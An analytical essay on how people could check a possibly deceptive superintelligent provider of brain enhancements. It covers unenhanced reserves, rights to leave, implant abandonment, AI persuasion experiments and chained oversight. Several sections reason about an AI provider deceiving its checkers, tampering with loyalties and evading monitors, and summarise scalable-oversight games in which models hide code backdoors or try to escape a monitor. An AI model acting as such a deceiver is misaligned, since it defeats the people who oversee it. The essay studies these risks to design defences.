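People who judge an enhancement can be wrong about it for decades, and an unenhanced reserve is meant to limit the harm from such a mistake. Nobody has worked out how large the reserve would have to be. Conservation biologists have a rule of thumb that an animal population needs about 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to keep its genetic variety over the long term. A few thousand people might therefore save the species, but they could not keep a modern society going. New Zealand, with about five million people, runs its own universities, hospitals and power stations, yet imports most of its medicines and all its advanced computer chips.

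The reserve's share of the population also matters. Suppose 90 million people in a country of 100 million take the memory treatment that causes dementia after fifteen years, and 60% of them fall ill. The ten million people in the reserve, including their children, would have 54 million patients to care for. If half the country had stayed unenhanced, 50 million people would have 30 million patients to care for, which would still be terrible but might be manageable.

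The unenhanced reserve should be separated from everything through which the provider could do harm. It needs its own food, water, medicines, software and power, and protection from any treatment that can spread between people. It also needs a policy on marriage with enhanced people if enhancements can be inherited. Several reserves on different continents would be safer than one, unless they all bought their medicines from the same factory. However, some members of a completely isolated reserve would die because it would have to refuse cures that enhanced doctors discover.

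Books are not enough to preserve knowledge. In the 2000s, the US agency that maintains nuclear weapons found that it could no longer make a material codenamed Fogbank. It had kept few records, and nearly everyone who had made the material in the 1980s had left. When engineers rebuilt the process, the product was at first not good enough. They eventually found that the original material had depended on an impurity in an ingredient, which the original workers hadn't known about. An unenhanced reserve would therefore have to keep making insulin, repairing transformers and training surgeons. It would also need brain scientists who did not learn their subject from the enhancement provider, or it might fail to recognise what had gone wrong with everyone else.

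### Who would stay behind?

Competition could empty the unenhanced reserve even if no one is forced to leave it. If enhanced people get the best jobs and 5% of the remaining members choose enhancement each year, about 36% of the original group will be left after twenty years. Parents who accept this disadvantage for themselves may be unwilling to impose it on their children.

METR (2026) ran into a small version of this problem with software developers. In August 2025 it began an experiment with 57 developers that randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. An increasing share of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which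 probably contributed, but it thinks the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI.

The developers felt this way even though the measured benefit was uncertain. In METR's earlier study, from the first half of 2025, AI had made experienced developers 19% slower. In the new one, returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both results were also compatible with no gain. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, since the people and tasks that would benefit most were missing from the study. Many people would be reluctant to give up a much better mind for life if they are reluctant to give up a tool for an afternoon, even when paid $50 an hour.

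Some groups do keep refusing technologies that most people around them use. The Amish of North America, who refuse cars and mains electricity on religious grounds, number about 400,000, and most of their children stay in the community. But they rely on outsiders for hospitals and military defence. People who decline an enhancement for religious reasons would also make a poor comparison group, because they differ from everyone else in many other ways, though this does not matter if the group serves only as a reserve.

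A government could instead pay people to remain unenhanced for ten years, then let them choose whether to take the enhancement and recruit others to replace them. METR is considering higher pay and shorter experiments for a similar reason. The replacements would have to be people who had never taken the enhancement, so the scheme would depend on children growing up without it. Some of them would later resent having been raised that way, with good reason if the enhancement turned out to be safe.

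### What each job is worth against error and deceit

Comparing enhanced people with an unenhanced group is most useful when the provider is honest. A large randomised trial is probably the only way to detect a small rise in a common illness, and an honest provider will help to keep the control group free of its influence. A deceptive provider of roughly human ability could try to hide a harm by causing the same harm in the control group, but it would have to interfere with news or hospitals in dozens of towns without any investigator noticing. A deceptive provider far smarter than its checkers might manage that, or choose a harm that nobody measures. Finding no difference between the groups would then be very weak evidence that the provider is honest.

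Unenhanced judges can help an honest provider that has misunderstood what people value, and the reversal test gives them some defence against their own conservatism. Against a human-level deceiver, they are worth having if officials choose them by lot before the first treatment and protect them from bribes and threats. They would be hard to corrupt in large numbers, and they would be suspicious of an abrupt change in views that always favours the provider. A far smarter provider could persuade them by ordinary speech, without altering their brains. Their approval should then count for almost nothing, but a veto over irreversible decisions would still force the provider to spend time winning them over.

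The reserve is the best protection of the three against honest error, because it works even if nobody foresees the harm or knows how to look for it. It should also work well against a human-level deceiver, which would have to deceive people who don't buy anything from it or let it alter anything. A provider far smarter than its checkers could still destroy the reserve or talk its members into leaving. Against such a provider, the reserve is useful mainly while the provider needs people's cooperation and would lose it by attacking the reserve.

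Leaving a reserve alone is also weak evidence that a provider is sincere. A sincere provider gives up little by doing so, while one that wants control over everyone must tolerate millions of people beyond its reach. But if control over the other 90% would be enough for its purposes, an insincere provider can easily wait.

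## What is a right to leave worth when the provider is stronger than anyone who could enforce it?

A reserve protects people who never took the enhancement. Those who did would need a right to leave the provider, which is different from being able to reverse the enhancement. Suppose surgeons could remove an implant without lasting effects, but the provider runs every hospital and refuses to do it. Users then cannot leave, even though the implant is reversible. By contrast, a man with a permanent gene edit can leave if he is free to skip the provider's check-ups, refuse further treatment and cut off contact. The provider then can't make any more changes to his brain.

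### When a right to leave is more than a formality

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening firm or organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining from within, which he called voice. Exit puts pressure on a firm by reducing its revenue. But Hirschman had seen Nigeria's state railway stay bad while its customers switched to lorries. The government covered the railway's losses, so its managers hardly suffered, and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained loudest. Exit therefore disciplines only an organisation that is hurt by losing people, and it can leave behind those least likely to object.

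Political philosophers have argued about how much a right to leave must include, usually in the case of strict religious or cultural communities inside liberal countries. Chandran Kukathas thinks the state should not interfere with such communities, even harsh ones, as long as they don't force anyone to stay. According to *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), a review of one of his books, he treats toleration as a first principle, so a community's limits on its members' autonomy are not enough to override it. A common objection is that badly treated people may be unable to leave. According to *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple* (Martínez Vera, 2013), a law thesis that criticises his view, Kukathas answers that the worse people's situation is, the stronger their incentive to leave.

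Susan Moller Okin thought that a formal right to leave was not enough. A girl who has had little schooling, owns nothing and has grown up believing she is inferior cannot realistically use it. She may accept the community's rules only because it raised her to. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's wish to protect freedom of conscience, but they also think that a right not to be coerced when leaving is insufficient unless people have the capabilities to leave.

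The value of a right to leave also depends on what happens to people afterwards. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, describes the "lost boys" of a polygamous American sect, some of whom left voluntarily and some of whom the sect's leader sent away. Many of those who left voluntarily struggled with unemployment and drugs, which may have discouraged other boys from following. Ben-Porath would keep the right to leave narrow, but have the wider society pay for what she calls entrance paths, such as adult education and help with housing.

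Okin's view fits enhancement better than Kukathas's. His point about incentives fails if an implant has altered its users' loyalties, because they could be very badly off and still not want to leave. But her view could let officials decide that people's wish to stay isn't really theirs and force them to give up enhancements that serve them well. Both philosophers were also writing about communities much weaker than the state around them, so a government could protect anyone who tried to leave. A government might not be able to protect people from a superintelligence.

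Applied to an enhancement, the debate suggests five tests of whether a right to leave is real:

- Recipients know that they may leave, and what will happen to them if they do.
- They have somewhere to go, where work and medical care don't depend on the provider.
- They are able to go, which means that they can afford it and that their health will survive it.
- Their wish to stay or leave is not the provider's doing.
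- Someone is willing to protect leavers and strong enough to do it.

### Patients whose implants lost their makers

Medical researchers already promise volunteers a right to leave. US federal rules, for example, require them to tell volunteers that they may stop taking part at any time without penalty. Leaving a drug trial usually means taking no more pills, but someone who leaves a brain-implant trial still has electrodes in her head. Removing them carries risks, and someone has to pay for it. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, people leaving such trials face complex decisions about surgical removal and need safeguards that respect their bodies.

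Sometimes the provider leaves before the user does. Second Sight, a Californian company, sold the Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people a crude form of artificial vision. It stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. In 2022, the journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that more than 350 people around the world had the company's implants and could no longer count on repairs. These patients were free to stop using the implant, but no other company could service it.

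A woman in an Australian trial wanted to keep her brain implant, but had to have it removed after its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. The implant recorded her brain activity and warned her of epileptic seizures, and she and her husband had tried to buy it. Okun, Marjenin and colleagues (2024), in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, quote a participant in that trial as saying, "They took away that part of me." Her right to withdraw did not help her, because it allowed her to leave the trial but not to keep the device. People who accept an enhancement may want to leave its provider and keep the benefit, and for that they need someone else who can maintain it.

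Okun and colleagues searched the medical literature for a definition of abandonment and found only seven relevant articles among 734. Their group, which included two people with implants, then proposed its own. On their definition, any of four failures counts as abandoning a patient:

- Nobody tells the patient, when asking for consent, what plans exist for medical, technical and financial support, or that there are none.
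- Those responsible stop reasonable support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime.
- They don't deal with an immediate need, such as an infection or a device that needs reprogramming.
- A trial fails, its consent process did not cover continued access to the device, and its organisers make no reasonable effort to arrange that access for patients who benefit.

A failed trial is not in itself abandonment, since stopping a useless or dangerous treatment is responsible. The definition would help recipients know what support to expect before they agree to an enhancement. But it ties support to a labelled lifetime, which a manufacturer can make short. It also provides no money to meet these duties. Okun and colleagues hope that it will lead to guidelines and laws, but even a law can't make a bankrupt company pay. Regulators could instead require manufacturers to deposit money, spare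 parts and full technical drawings with an independent body in advance.

### Why low exit rates prove little

An implant that acts on the brain could make people want to keep it even if it harms them, so the provider might point out that hardly anyone leaves, but this would be weak evidence that the implant helps them. The woman in the Australian trial also wanted to keep her implant. Her wish was good evidence that it helped her, because it only recorded her brain activity and had no direct way to make her like it.

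All three kinds of false offer are likely to have a low exit rate. People with altered loyalties don't want to leave, people who depend on the provider's upkeep can't safely do without it, and people whose treatment will cause dementia in fifteen years don't yet know that they should leave. Suppose a low exit rate means losing fewer than one user in a hundred each year, and 95% of sincere offers would have one, as would 99% of offers that alter loyalties, 97% of those that create dependence and 95% of those with a delayed harm. If the three kinds are equally common, 97% of false offers would have a low exit rate. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.95 / 0.97, or about 0.98, so seeing a low exit rate would lower confidence that an offer is sincere from 50% to 49.5%.

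On the same figures, a high exit rate would raise confidence that the offer is sincere to about 63%, because 5% of sincere offers have a high exit rate and only 3% of false ones do. It would show that people can leave, but also suggest that the enhancement isn't very good. A provider could produce this evidence too, by letting people leave when it had no use for them.

Officials can learn more by watching how exits respond to bad news. Suppose independent doctors prove that an implant raises the risk of a stroke. There may be a 70% chance that exits rise sharply if the provider is sincere, but only a 20% chance if the implant has altered users' loyalties. Officials who were 50% confident that the provider is sincere should then become 78% confident if exits rise sharply, and 27% confident if they don't. But users may have good reasons to stay if the extra risk is small. A provider that expected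 this test could also make users loyal in a way that still let them leave after a health warning.

Officials could also test directly whether recipients can leave if they try. They could secretly choose 200 recipients by lot, pay them to ask to leave, and record how long each departure takes, what it costs and who tries to stop it. This test would not show whether anyone has tampered with recipients' desire to leave.

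### Persuasion without an implant

A provider could weaken people's wish to leave by talking to them, without directly altering their brains. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 written conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared each shift in opinion with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

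| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then received eight more hours of coaching, which let them question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. An AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity.

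The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of about 55 words with a delay of 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits and about 37 without them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

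When the researchers questioned people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about public policy, so the results don't show how far an AI could change a decision about someone's own brain. The experiments also didn't test the effect of talking to the same AI every day for years, as recipients of an enhancement might.

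These results suggest that the provider should have no right to talk to someone who has asked to leave, or should at least have to write at human speed and length. They also suggest that anyone who wants to join or renew should first spend several months without contact with the provider. A waiting period before leaving would instead give the provider time to persuade the person to stay.

An AI may also change what people want without trying to deceive them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a system built to fulfil people's wishes will tend to change those wishes, and that people can still feel in control as this happens. In their simple simulations, an AI that could affect people's values changed them drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Real people are much more complicated,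 but the argument matters because it applies even to honest providers. A well-meaning provider might slowly make its users unable to imagine leaving, and take their contentment as a sign of success.

People can become attached to an AI that is much less capable than a superintelligence. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought the old model back for paying customers, then retired it from its chatbot in February 2026, despite further protests. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, so the protesters were a small, unrepresentative minority. Some valued it for its style or its help with their work, and their attachment doesn't prove that the model had manipulated them. But the episode shows that when someone has to withdraw a harmful enhancement, the people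 it harms may be the ones who campaign to keep it.

### Making a stronger party keep its word

Even people who are sure they want to leave need someone to stop the provider from blocking them. Every Soviet constitution from 1924 onwards gave the republics the right to secede. When Lithuania declared its independence in March 1990, the Soviet government cut off its oil, and in January 1991 an attack by Soviet troops in Vilnius left fourteen civilians dead. Lithuania and the other republics were able to leave only once the central government was too weak to hold them.

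A promise binds a stronger party only if that party would lose something by breaking it. Suppose people's cooperation is worth 10 units a year to the provider, and each year there is a 20% chance that the provider stops needing them. It can expect to need them for five years, including the present one, so their cooperation is worth 50 units. If people would stop cooperating as soon as the provider blocked anyone from leaving, it does better to keep its promise to let people leave unless blocking exits is worth more than 50 units. Suppose robots then replace many human workers, and the yearly chance rises to 50%. The provider can now expect to need people for only two years, so the promise is safe only if blocking exits is worth less than 20 units.

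People could therefore lose their protection without anyone breaking a rule. The provider would also know better than they would how much longer it needed them. Anyone who planned to stay until the provider first broke its promise might discover the breach too late to leave.

Sometimes a strong party gains by making itself easier to punish. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, since few people would do business with a company whose promises no court could enforce. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made a similar argument about the English Crown, which had often treated its lenders badly. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament had much more power over the king, and lenders trusted the government more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

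A sincere provider could use the same method, for example by letting an independent authority hold the only switches for half its computers, with the right to turn them off if anyone prevented a recipient from leaving. This would be some evidence of sincerity, because only a provider that planned to block exits would expect to lose the computers. But the threat works only if the provider hasn't copied itself elsewhere or found a way around the switches. People could check this fairly well for a system of human ability, but they would have little hope of being sure about a much smarter one.

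The guarantor may also want people to stay. More than two and a half million people, many of them young and skilled, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and its government then built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. A government whose best scientists and officers were enhanced would have a similar motive, especially if a rival country had enhanced its own. It might guarantee the right to leave in peacetime and suspend it in a crisis, when a recipient might most need to get away from the provider.

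### Keeping the way out in human hands

People would depend less on the provider's promises if they controlled the means of leaving. Human-run factories and a power switch added by their own engineers would let them leave without the provider's agreement, and would also help them test an enhancement. Clinics for people who are leaving could block radio signals and use no equipment from the provider. If an enhancement needs a monthly dose, the factories should store enough for people to come off it slowly, which would mean 60 million doses for ten million recipients and a six-month withdrawal.

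The planners would have to prepare for everyone leaving at once. Suppose a country has 500 surgical teams that can each remove two implants a day, 250 days a year. Together they can remove 250,000 a year, which is plenty if 1% of ten million users leave annually. If doctors discover a serious danger and all ten million want their implants out, the last patient will wait 40 years. A power switch is therefore much more useful than a right to surgery, provided that an implant without power is safe to leave in place.

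Leavers also need a life to go to. An unenhanced reserve could take them in, but many would have jobs and families among the enhanced. An engineer who gives up her implant may lose her job and find that her friends have to slow down when they talk to her. Some loss is unavoidable when people give up something useful. Ben-Porath cites Jacob Levy's remark that a culture people could leave without losing anything would not be a culture. Losses that other people impose are easier to prevent. The law could forbid employers to demand an enhancement for work that doesn't need one, and a public fund could pay for retraining. Ben-Porath thinks the society that people enter should pay for their entrance, and a further reason for that here is that leavers would still depend on the provider if it paid.

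None of this would help someone who no longer wanted to leave. The provider could also take back control if it became strong enough to seize the factories and clinics. Until then, human control of them would make it harder for the provider to break its promise, because it would have to attack them instead of merely refusing to help.

### What exit can do while the provider needs people

A right to leave can have value even against a stronger party. Employers are usually far stronger than any one worker, but they often treat workers better when those workers can find other jobs. If the provider needs people to run its power stations, it has the same reason to keep them willing to work, even if no court or army could punish it. It might correct faults, answer questions and leave critics alone to avoid losing staff.

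One person's departure has little effect, so this pressure depends on many people acting together. If a grid needs 5,000 engineers, the provider can train replacements for 50 who leave, but the power may fail if 2,000 leave in the same week. Engineers could agree in advance to stop work if inspectors find that the provider has prevented anyone from leaving. They would need a communication channel that the provider can't read or disrupt.

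Hirschman's argument also assumes that an organisation keeps people by improving what it offers. A provider with access to their brains could instead make them want to stay, which might take fewer resources. It wouldn't have to alter everyone. If 5,000 engineers and a few thousand soldiers stayed loyal, the provider could let millions of other people go. The right to leave therefore puts pressure on a provider only if the people it needs most can still judge it for themselves.

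### From an honest provider to a far smarter deceiver

The right to leave is most useful when the provider is honest but mistaken. People will notice some harms before any researcher does, and if they are free to go, leaving will protect them and warn the provider. An honest provider would also agree to independent supplies and pay into a fund before problems arose. Those arrangements matter because even an honest provider can break down or lose its resources, as Second Sight did. The main gap is that people may gradually become dependent without either side intending it.

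Governments can enforce the right to leave against a deceptive provider of about human ability as they would against a criminal company, by searching its premises, seizing its computers and prosecuting the people who help it. They can also demand that it hand over its recipes and train independent surgeons before it treats anyone. If 80% of sincere providers and 30% of deceptive ones would agree to this demand, agreement raises confidence that the offer is sincere from 50% to 73%. A promise that people may leave should hardly raise confidence, because a deceptive provider can make it as easily as a sincere one.

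A deceptive provider far smarter than its checkers could promise to let people leave, keep that promise for years, and use the time to make sure that few people wanted to. Its good behaviour would therefore be almost no evidence that it was sincere. The right to leave would still protect some people while the provider had something to lose by stopping them, but it would no longer protect them once the provider didn't need anyone.

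The power to refuse is the most dependable part of the right to leave, because people can use it before the provider alters their brains. The provider may already have spent months talking to them and may be more persuasive than any person they have met. But someone who refuses doesn't have to remove an implant, find another source of doses or rebuild their old life.

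## Do the safeguards work better together?

Every safeguard has gaps, so people could insist on several at once. A false offer would then have to get past all of them. This helps more if the safeguards fail for separate reasons.

Suppose people run three tests, and a false offer has a 10% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, so that passing one makes an offer no more likely to pass the others, a false offer passes all three 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the provider controls what all three tests report, perhaps because it wrote the software for the laboratory that runs them. In that case a false offer always passes. The overall chance is then

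0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.3007

or 30.07%, about 300 times the figure for independent tests. If 95% of sincere offers pass each test, about 86% pass all three. Passing would raise confidence in the offer from 50% to 99.9% if the tests were independent, but only to 74% with the shared weakness.

Almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the provider controls the reports, so improving the tests themselves barely reduces it:

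| Change to the three tests | Chance that a false offer passes everything |
|---|---|
| None | 30.1% |
| Add a fourth test with the same weakness | 30.0% |
| Cut the chance of passing each test from 10% to 1% | 30.0% |
| Halve the chance that the provider controls the reports | 15.1% |
| Add a test outside the provider's control that half of false offers pass | 15.0% |
| Add a test outside the provider's control that 10% of false offers pass | 3.0% |

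A mediocre test that the provider can't influence is far more useful here than an excellent one that it can. Adding a fourth test with the same weakness slightly lowers the confidence that passing every test supports, from 74% to 73%, because it rejects another 5% of sincere offers while stopping almost no false ones.

### What the safeguards have in common

A trial, a reversal test and a comparison with unenhanced people may all use the same model of brain scanner. If its software hides a change, all three will miss it. Physicists on the OPERA experiment made an honest mistake of this kind in 2011, when they reported that neutrinos had travelled from Geneva to central Italy slightly faster than light. Two months later they repeated the measurement with a different kind of beam and got nearly the same result, because both measurements relied on timing equipment with a loose fibre-optic cable.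 Another team in the same laboratory, using its own detector, found that the neutrinos did not travel faster than light.

Separate checkers may also rely on the same source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials claimed the country had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Intelligence agencies had circulated many reports about them, but most of the evidence came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted he had lied. Similarly, trial doctors, unenhanced judges and officials could all learn about enhanced people from a single set of hospital records.

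A shared theory can be just as limiting, because it determines what people think to measure. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and few looked for an infection until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the responsible bacterium in the 1980s. If every inspector believes that an implant in the brain's memory system can't affect loyalty, none will test whether it does. AI checkers might not correct this, since models from different companies already make many of the same errors. The danger is greatest if the provider taught the inspectors neuroscience.

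Human checkers may use separate instruments, records and theories, but they all share the limits of the human brain. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that these shared limits can make several checks fail at once. In his first example, a central bank may explain little of its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else. One of these checks can fail without the others because legislators, helped by their own economists, can see for themselves whether inflation is on target.

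If a superintelligence held a similar office, its overseers might be unable to follow its reasoning, judge its answers or stop it from evading a penalty. Rost concludes that all three checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance independently. He assumes the system at least tries to do its job, so the checks could fail together even if nobody lied. His argument is philosophical, and he doesn't estimate how strong the effect would be.

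Rost thinks other protections could fail through separate processes, such as people losing the power to shut the system down or the institutions around it collapsing. That is a reason to combine tests, which need good judgement, with arrangements that need less of it. For instance, members of an unenhanced reserve would stay free of a harmful implant even if every expert had wrongly declared it safe.

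### Enhancing people in small steps

If the checkers' ability is the problem, people could try to raise it gradually. They would enhance a few volunteers slightly and let everyone else examine them for a year or two. Once the volunteers had passed, they would help to check the next, slightly stronger enhancement, so that nobody would have to judge people far cleverer than themselves.

Bostrom described such a scheme in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in discussing institution design. He meant it mainly for emulations, which are hypothetical copies of human brains running on computers. A few emulations receive a new enhancement, and a panel of emulations that have not received it studies the effects. The rest receive it only when the panel is satisfied that it hasn't corrupted anyone's motives. Emulations that fail the review get no further enhancements and lose their say in important decisions.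 The group becomes more capable in small steps, and the checkers at each step are only slightly less capable than those they examine.

This scheme suits emulations better than people. Engineers could copy an emulation before enhancing it, test the enhanced copy in thousands of staged situations, and go back to the original if the copy behaved badly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes that someone who modifies their own mind should leave an earlier version behind to examine the new one and undo the change if necessary. The commenter thinks this would work much better if the modified version stayed honest about what it was like. They also expect any fixed set of rules to become a useless formality eventually, so they would let some version of the person revise them. But a corrupted version could then revise the rules to get rid of its examiner.

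A living person can't leave a copy behind. The closest substitutes are old friends who have not taken the enhancement, and a detailed record of what the person used to believe and do.

### Evidence from games between AI models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a similar chain of checkers would work for AI. In their version, a trusted weak model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model stronger still. They began by having language models play four games, in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to prevent it:

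- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify and vote out a secret killer (the Houdini), who eliminates one player each night.
- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard decides which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its usual tests, and the Guard looks for hidden behaviour.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. Another model narrates the story and decides after five rounds whether the AI got out.

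They turned the results into Elo ratings, a points system from chess. If a player's opponent is d points ahead, the player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

so a player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model received separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A gap of 400 points in general ability means that voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The Houdini's advantage in a particular game may be larger or smaller, because hiding something may be harder or easier than finding it.

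They then fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with general ability, and calculated the chance that a chain of Guards would succeed across a 400-point gap. For each game they used the number of steps that worked best, and they counted the chain as a success only if every step succeeded.

| Game | Role that gains more from general ability | Calculated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
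| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the others, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. Success also tends to fall as the gap grows.

These figures are extrapolations, because nobody ran a complete chain and the models in the study were at most 274 points apart. The calculation treats each step as a separate contest, although an error at one step could affect the next. The Houdinis deceived because they were instructed to, so the games don't show what a system with its own long-term aims would do. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis produced more flaws that worked but were no better at hiding them, and the flaws were often obvious to humans.

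### When small steps help

The mathematics behind the chain is useful even if the exact percentages are not. Let g be the gap in general ability between the starting checkers and the final deceiver, and n the number of equal steps. Let a be the advantage, in points, that a checker has over a deceiver of the same general ability. If both roles gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, the chance that every step succeeds is

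[1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400)]^(−n)

More steps make each contest easier but add more contests to win. The table shows what happens with a gap of 800 points.

| Checker's chance against an equally able deceiver | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% (a = 600) | 24% | 58% | 68% |
| 50% (a = 0) | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Small steps help a lot if catching a deception is much easier than carrying one out. If the two are equally hard, a single leap gives the best chance, and that chance is tiny. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern over a wide range of values. The case for small steps therefore depends on whether checking is easier than producing, which Christiano and Wentworth dispute. The answer may also change as ability rises. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, but one step was best for larger gaps because Houdinis gained more from extra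 ability than Guards did.

The games are only an analogy for enhanced people, who have friends, bodies and decades of history that a checker can draw on. Engels and colleagues reran each pair of models in Wargames fifty times from the same starting point, but a checker can't do that with a person. Ratings based on votes for chatbot answers also don't translate into any measure of human intelligence.

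The most important difference is that the opponent in the games is only slightly stronger than the checker at each step. Enhanced volunteers would also be only slightly cleverer than the people examining them, but the provider that designed their implants would be much cleverer. Suppose the provider starts 2,000 points ahead of everyone, and each enhancement raises people by 100 points. After four steps, the checkers are still 1,600 points behind it. They may judge one another quite well, but a deceptive provider would choose tampering that doesn't show in ordinary conversation or behaviour.

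### A corrupted first step

Suppose a panel of ordinary people catches tampering 80% of the time. Five such panels working independently would all miss it only 0.03% of the time. But in a chain of enhancements, the recipients of the first sit on the panels that check the later ones. A provider that tampers with the first enhancement has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, and the recipients' loyalty to the provider outweighs their honesty, they will approve whatever it sends, so the later panels add almost no protection, however intelligent their members become. Their intelligence may even make things worse, since other people will have good reason to defer to them on everything else.

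A deceptive provider also has a reason to act early, because the first panel is the least capable one it will face and officials may relax when the first enhancement is so slight. Officials should spend more time on the first step than on any other.

Tampering could also be too gradual for any single panel to notice. Suppose each enhancement raises recipients' trust in the provider by two points on a scale from 0 to 100. Each panel compares the new recipients with people one enhancement behind them and finds no clear difference, but after twenty enhancements trust has risen by 40 points. Officials can guard against this by also comparing every new group with unenhanced people and with records from before the first enhancement. A large total change would be reason for officials to stop and investigate before the next enhancement, though it would not prove tampering.

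They could also keep unenhanced people on every panel and let them stop the process. These members might not understand the most advanced recipients, but they could ask several slightly enhanced colleagues to explain, then compare the explanations. The commenter under *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests a similar arrangement for modified minds, in which a much older version passes its judgements to an intermediate one that can still change course.

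The risk also builds up if the process never ends. Engels and colleagues calculate a "control half-life" for oversight repeated at regular intervals, when a single failure means losing control permanently. If each round has an independent 10% chance of failure, the half-life is ln(0.5) / ln(0.9), or about 6.6 rounds. With a new enhancement every two years, people would be more likely than not to have lost control after about 13 years.

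### Starting without the provider

To protect the first step, human scientists could enhance the first group of people themselves. That group would then be somewhat better than today's experts at judging the AI provider's offer, and would owe the provider nothing.

*Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that people come "pre-aligned" because even the most intelligent have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Modestly enhanced people would keep a human brain and human emotions, so others could still understand them. The page acknowledges that such a group might try to seize power, but describes this problem as manageable if the members are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. It does not guarantee that the biology will work, and it predicts that the enhanced researchers would need years or decades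 to make AI safe.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt, who works on "human intelligence amplification", makes a broader case for it. He argues that doing good generally takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Extra intelligence should therefore help people who are trying to do good more than those who would cause harm. It should help most with problems that allow only one attempt, because people have to solve those by thinking rather than by trial and error. Irreversibly enhancing the whole population is such a problem, although tsvibt's main concern is the risk that AI will kill everyone.

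One objection to enhancing intelligence is that some of the enhanced people would build dangerous AI sooner. tsvibt replies that a society which directs its ablest people into such work already has a serious problem, and that solving it will probably take more intelligence too. But a few hundred talented engineers could speed up AI within years, while reforming a society might take generations, so the harm could come first. His post gives only the reasons to expect enhancement to help and leaves the case against it for later.

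A human-led step would improve the checking mainly if the people it enhanced invented better tests. One possible method is to select embryos that carry many of the common gene variants associated with higher intelligence. Even if this eventually produced people three standard deviations above today's average, a level that about one person in 740 reaches now, they would need some 25 years to grow up and train, and they would still be far behind a superintelligence. If they narrowed an Elo gap of 2,000 points to 1,800, their chance of winning a direct contest would rise from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 32,000. They would do more good by inventing tests that don't require anyone to outwit the provider, such as a reliable measurement of how strongly an implant affects trust.

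The plan also loses its main advantage if the provider helps. *Why would making humans smarter help?* suggests that a specialised AI for biotechnology might speed up the work. Such a system could be much safer than a superintelligence, but the first step would no longer be independent if the provider had designed the system or chosen its training data.

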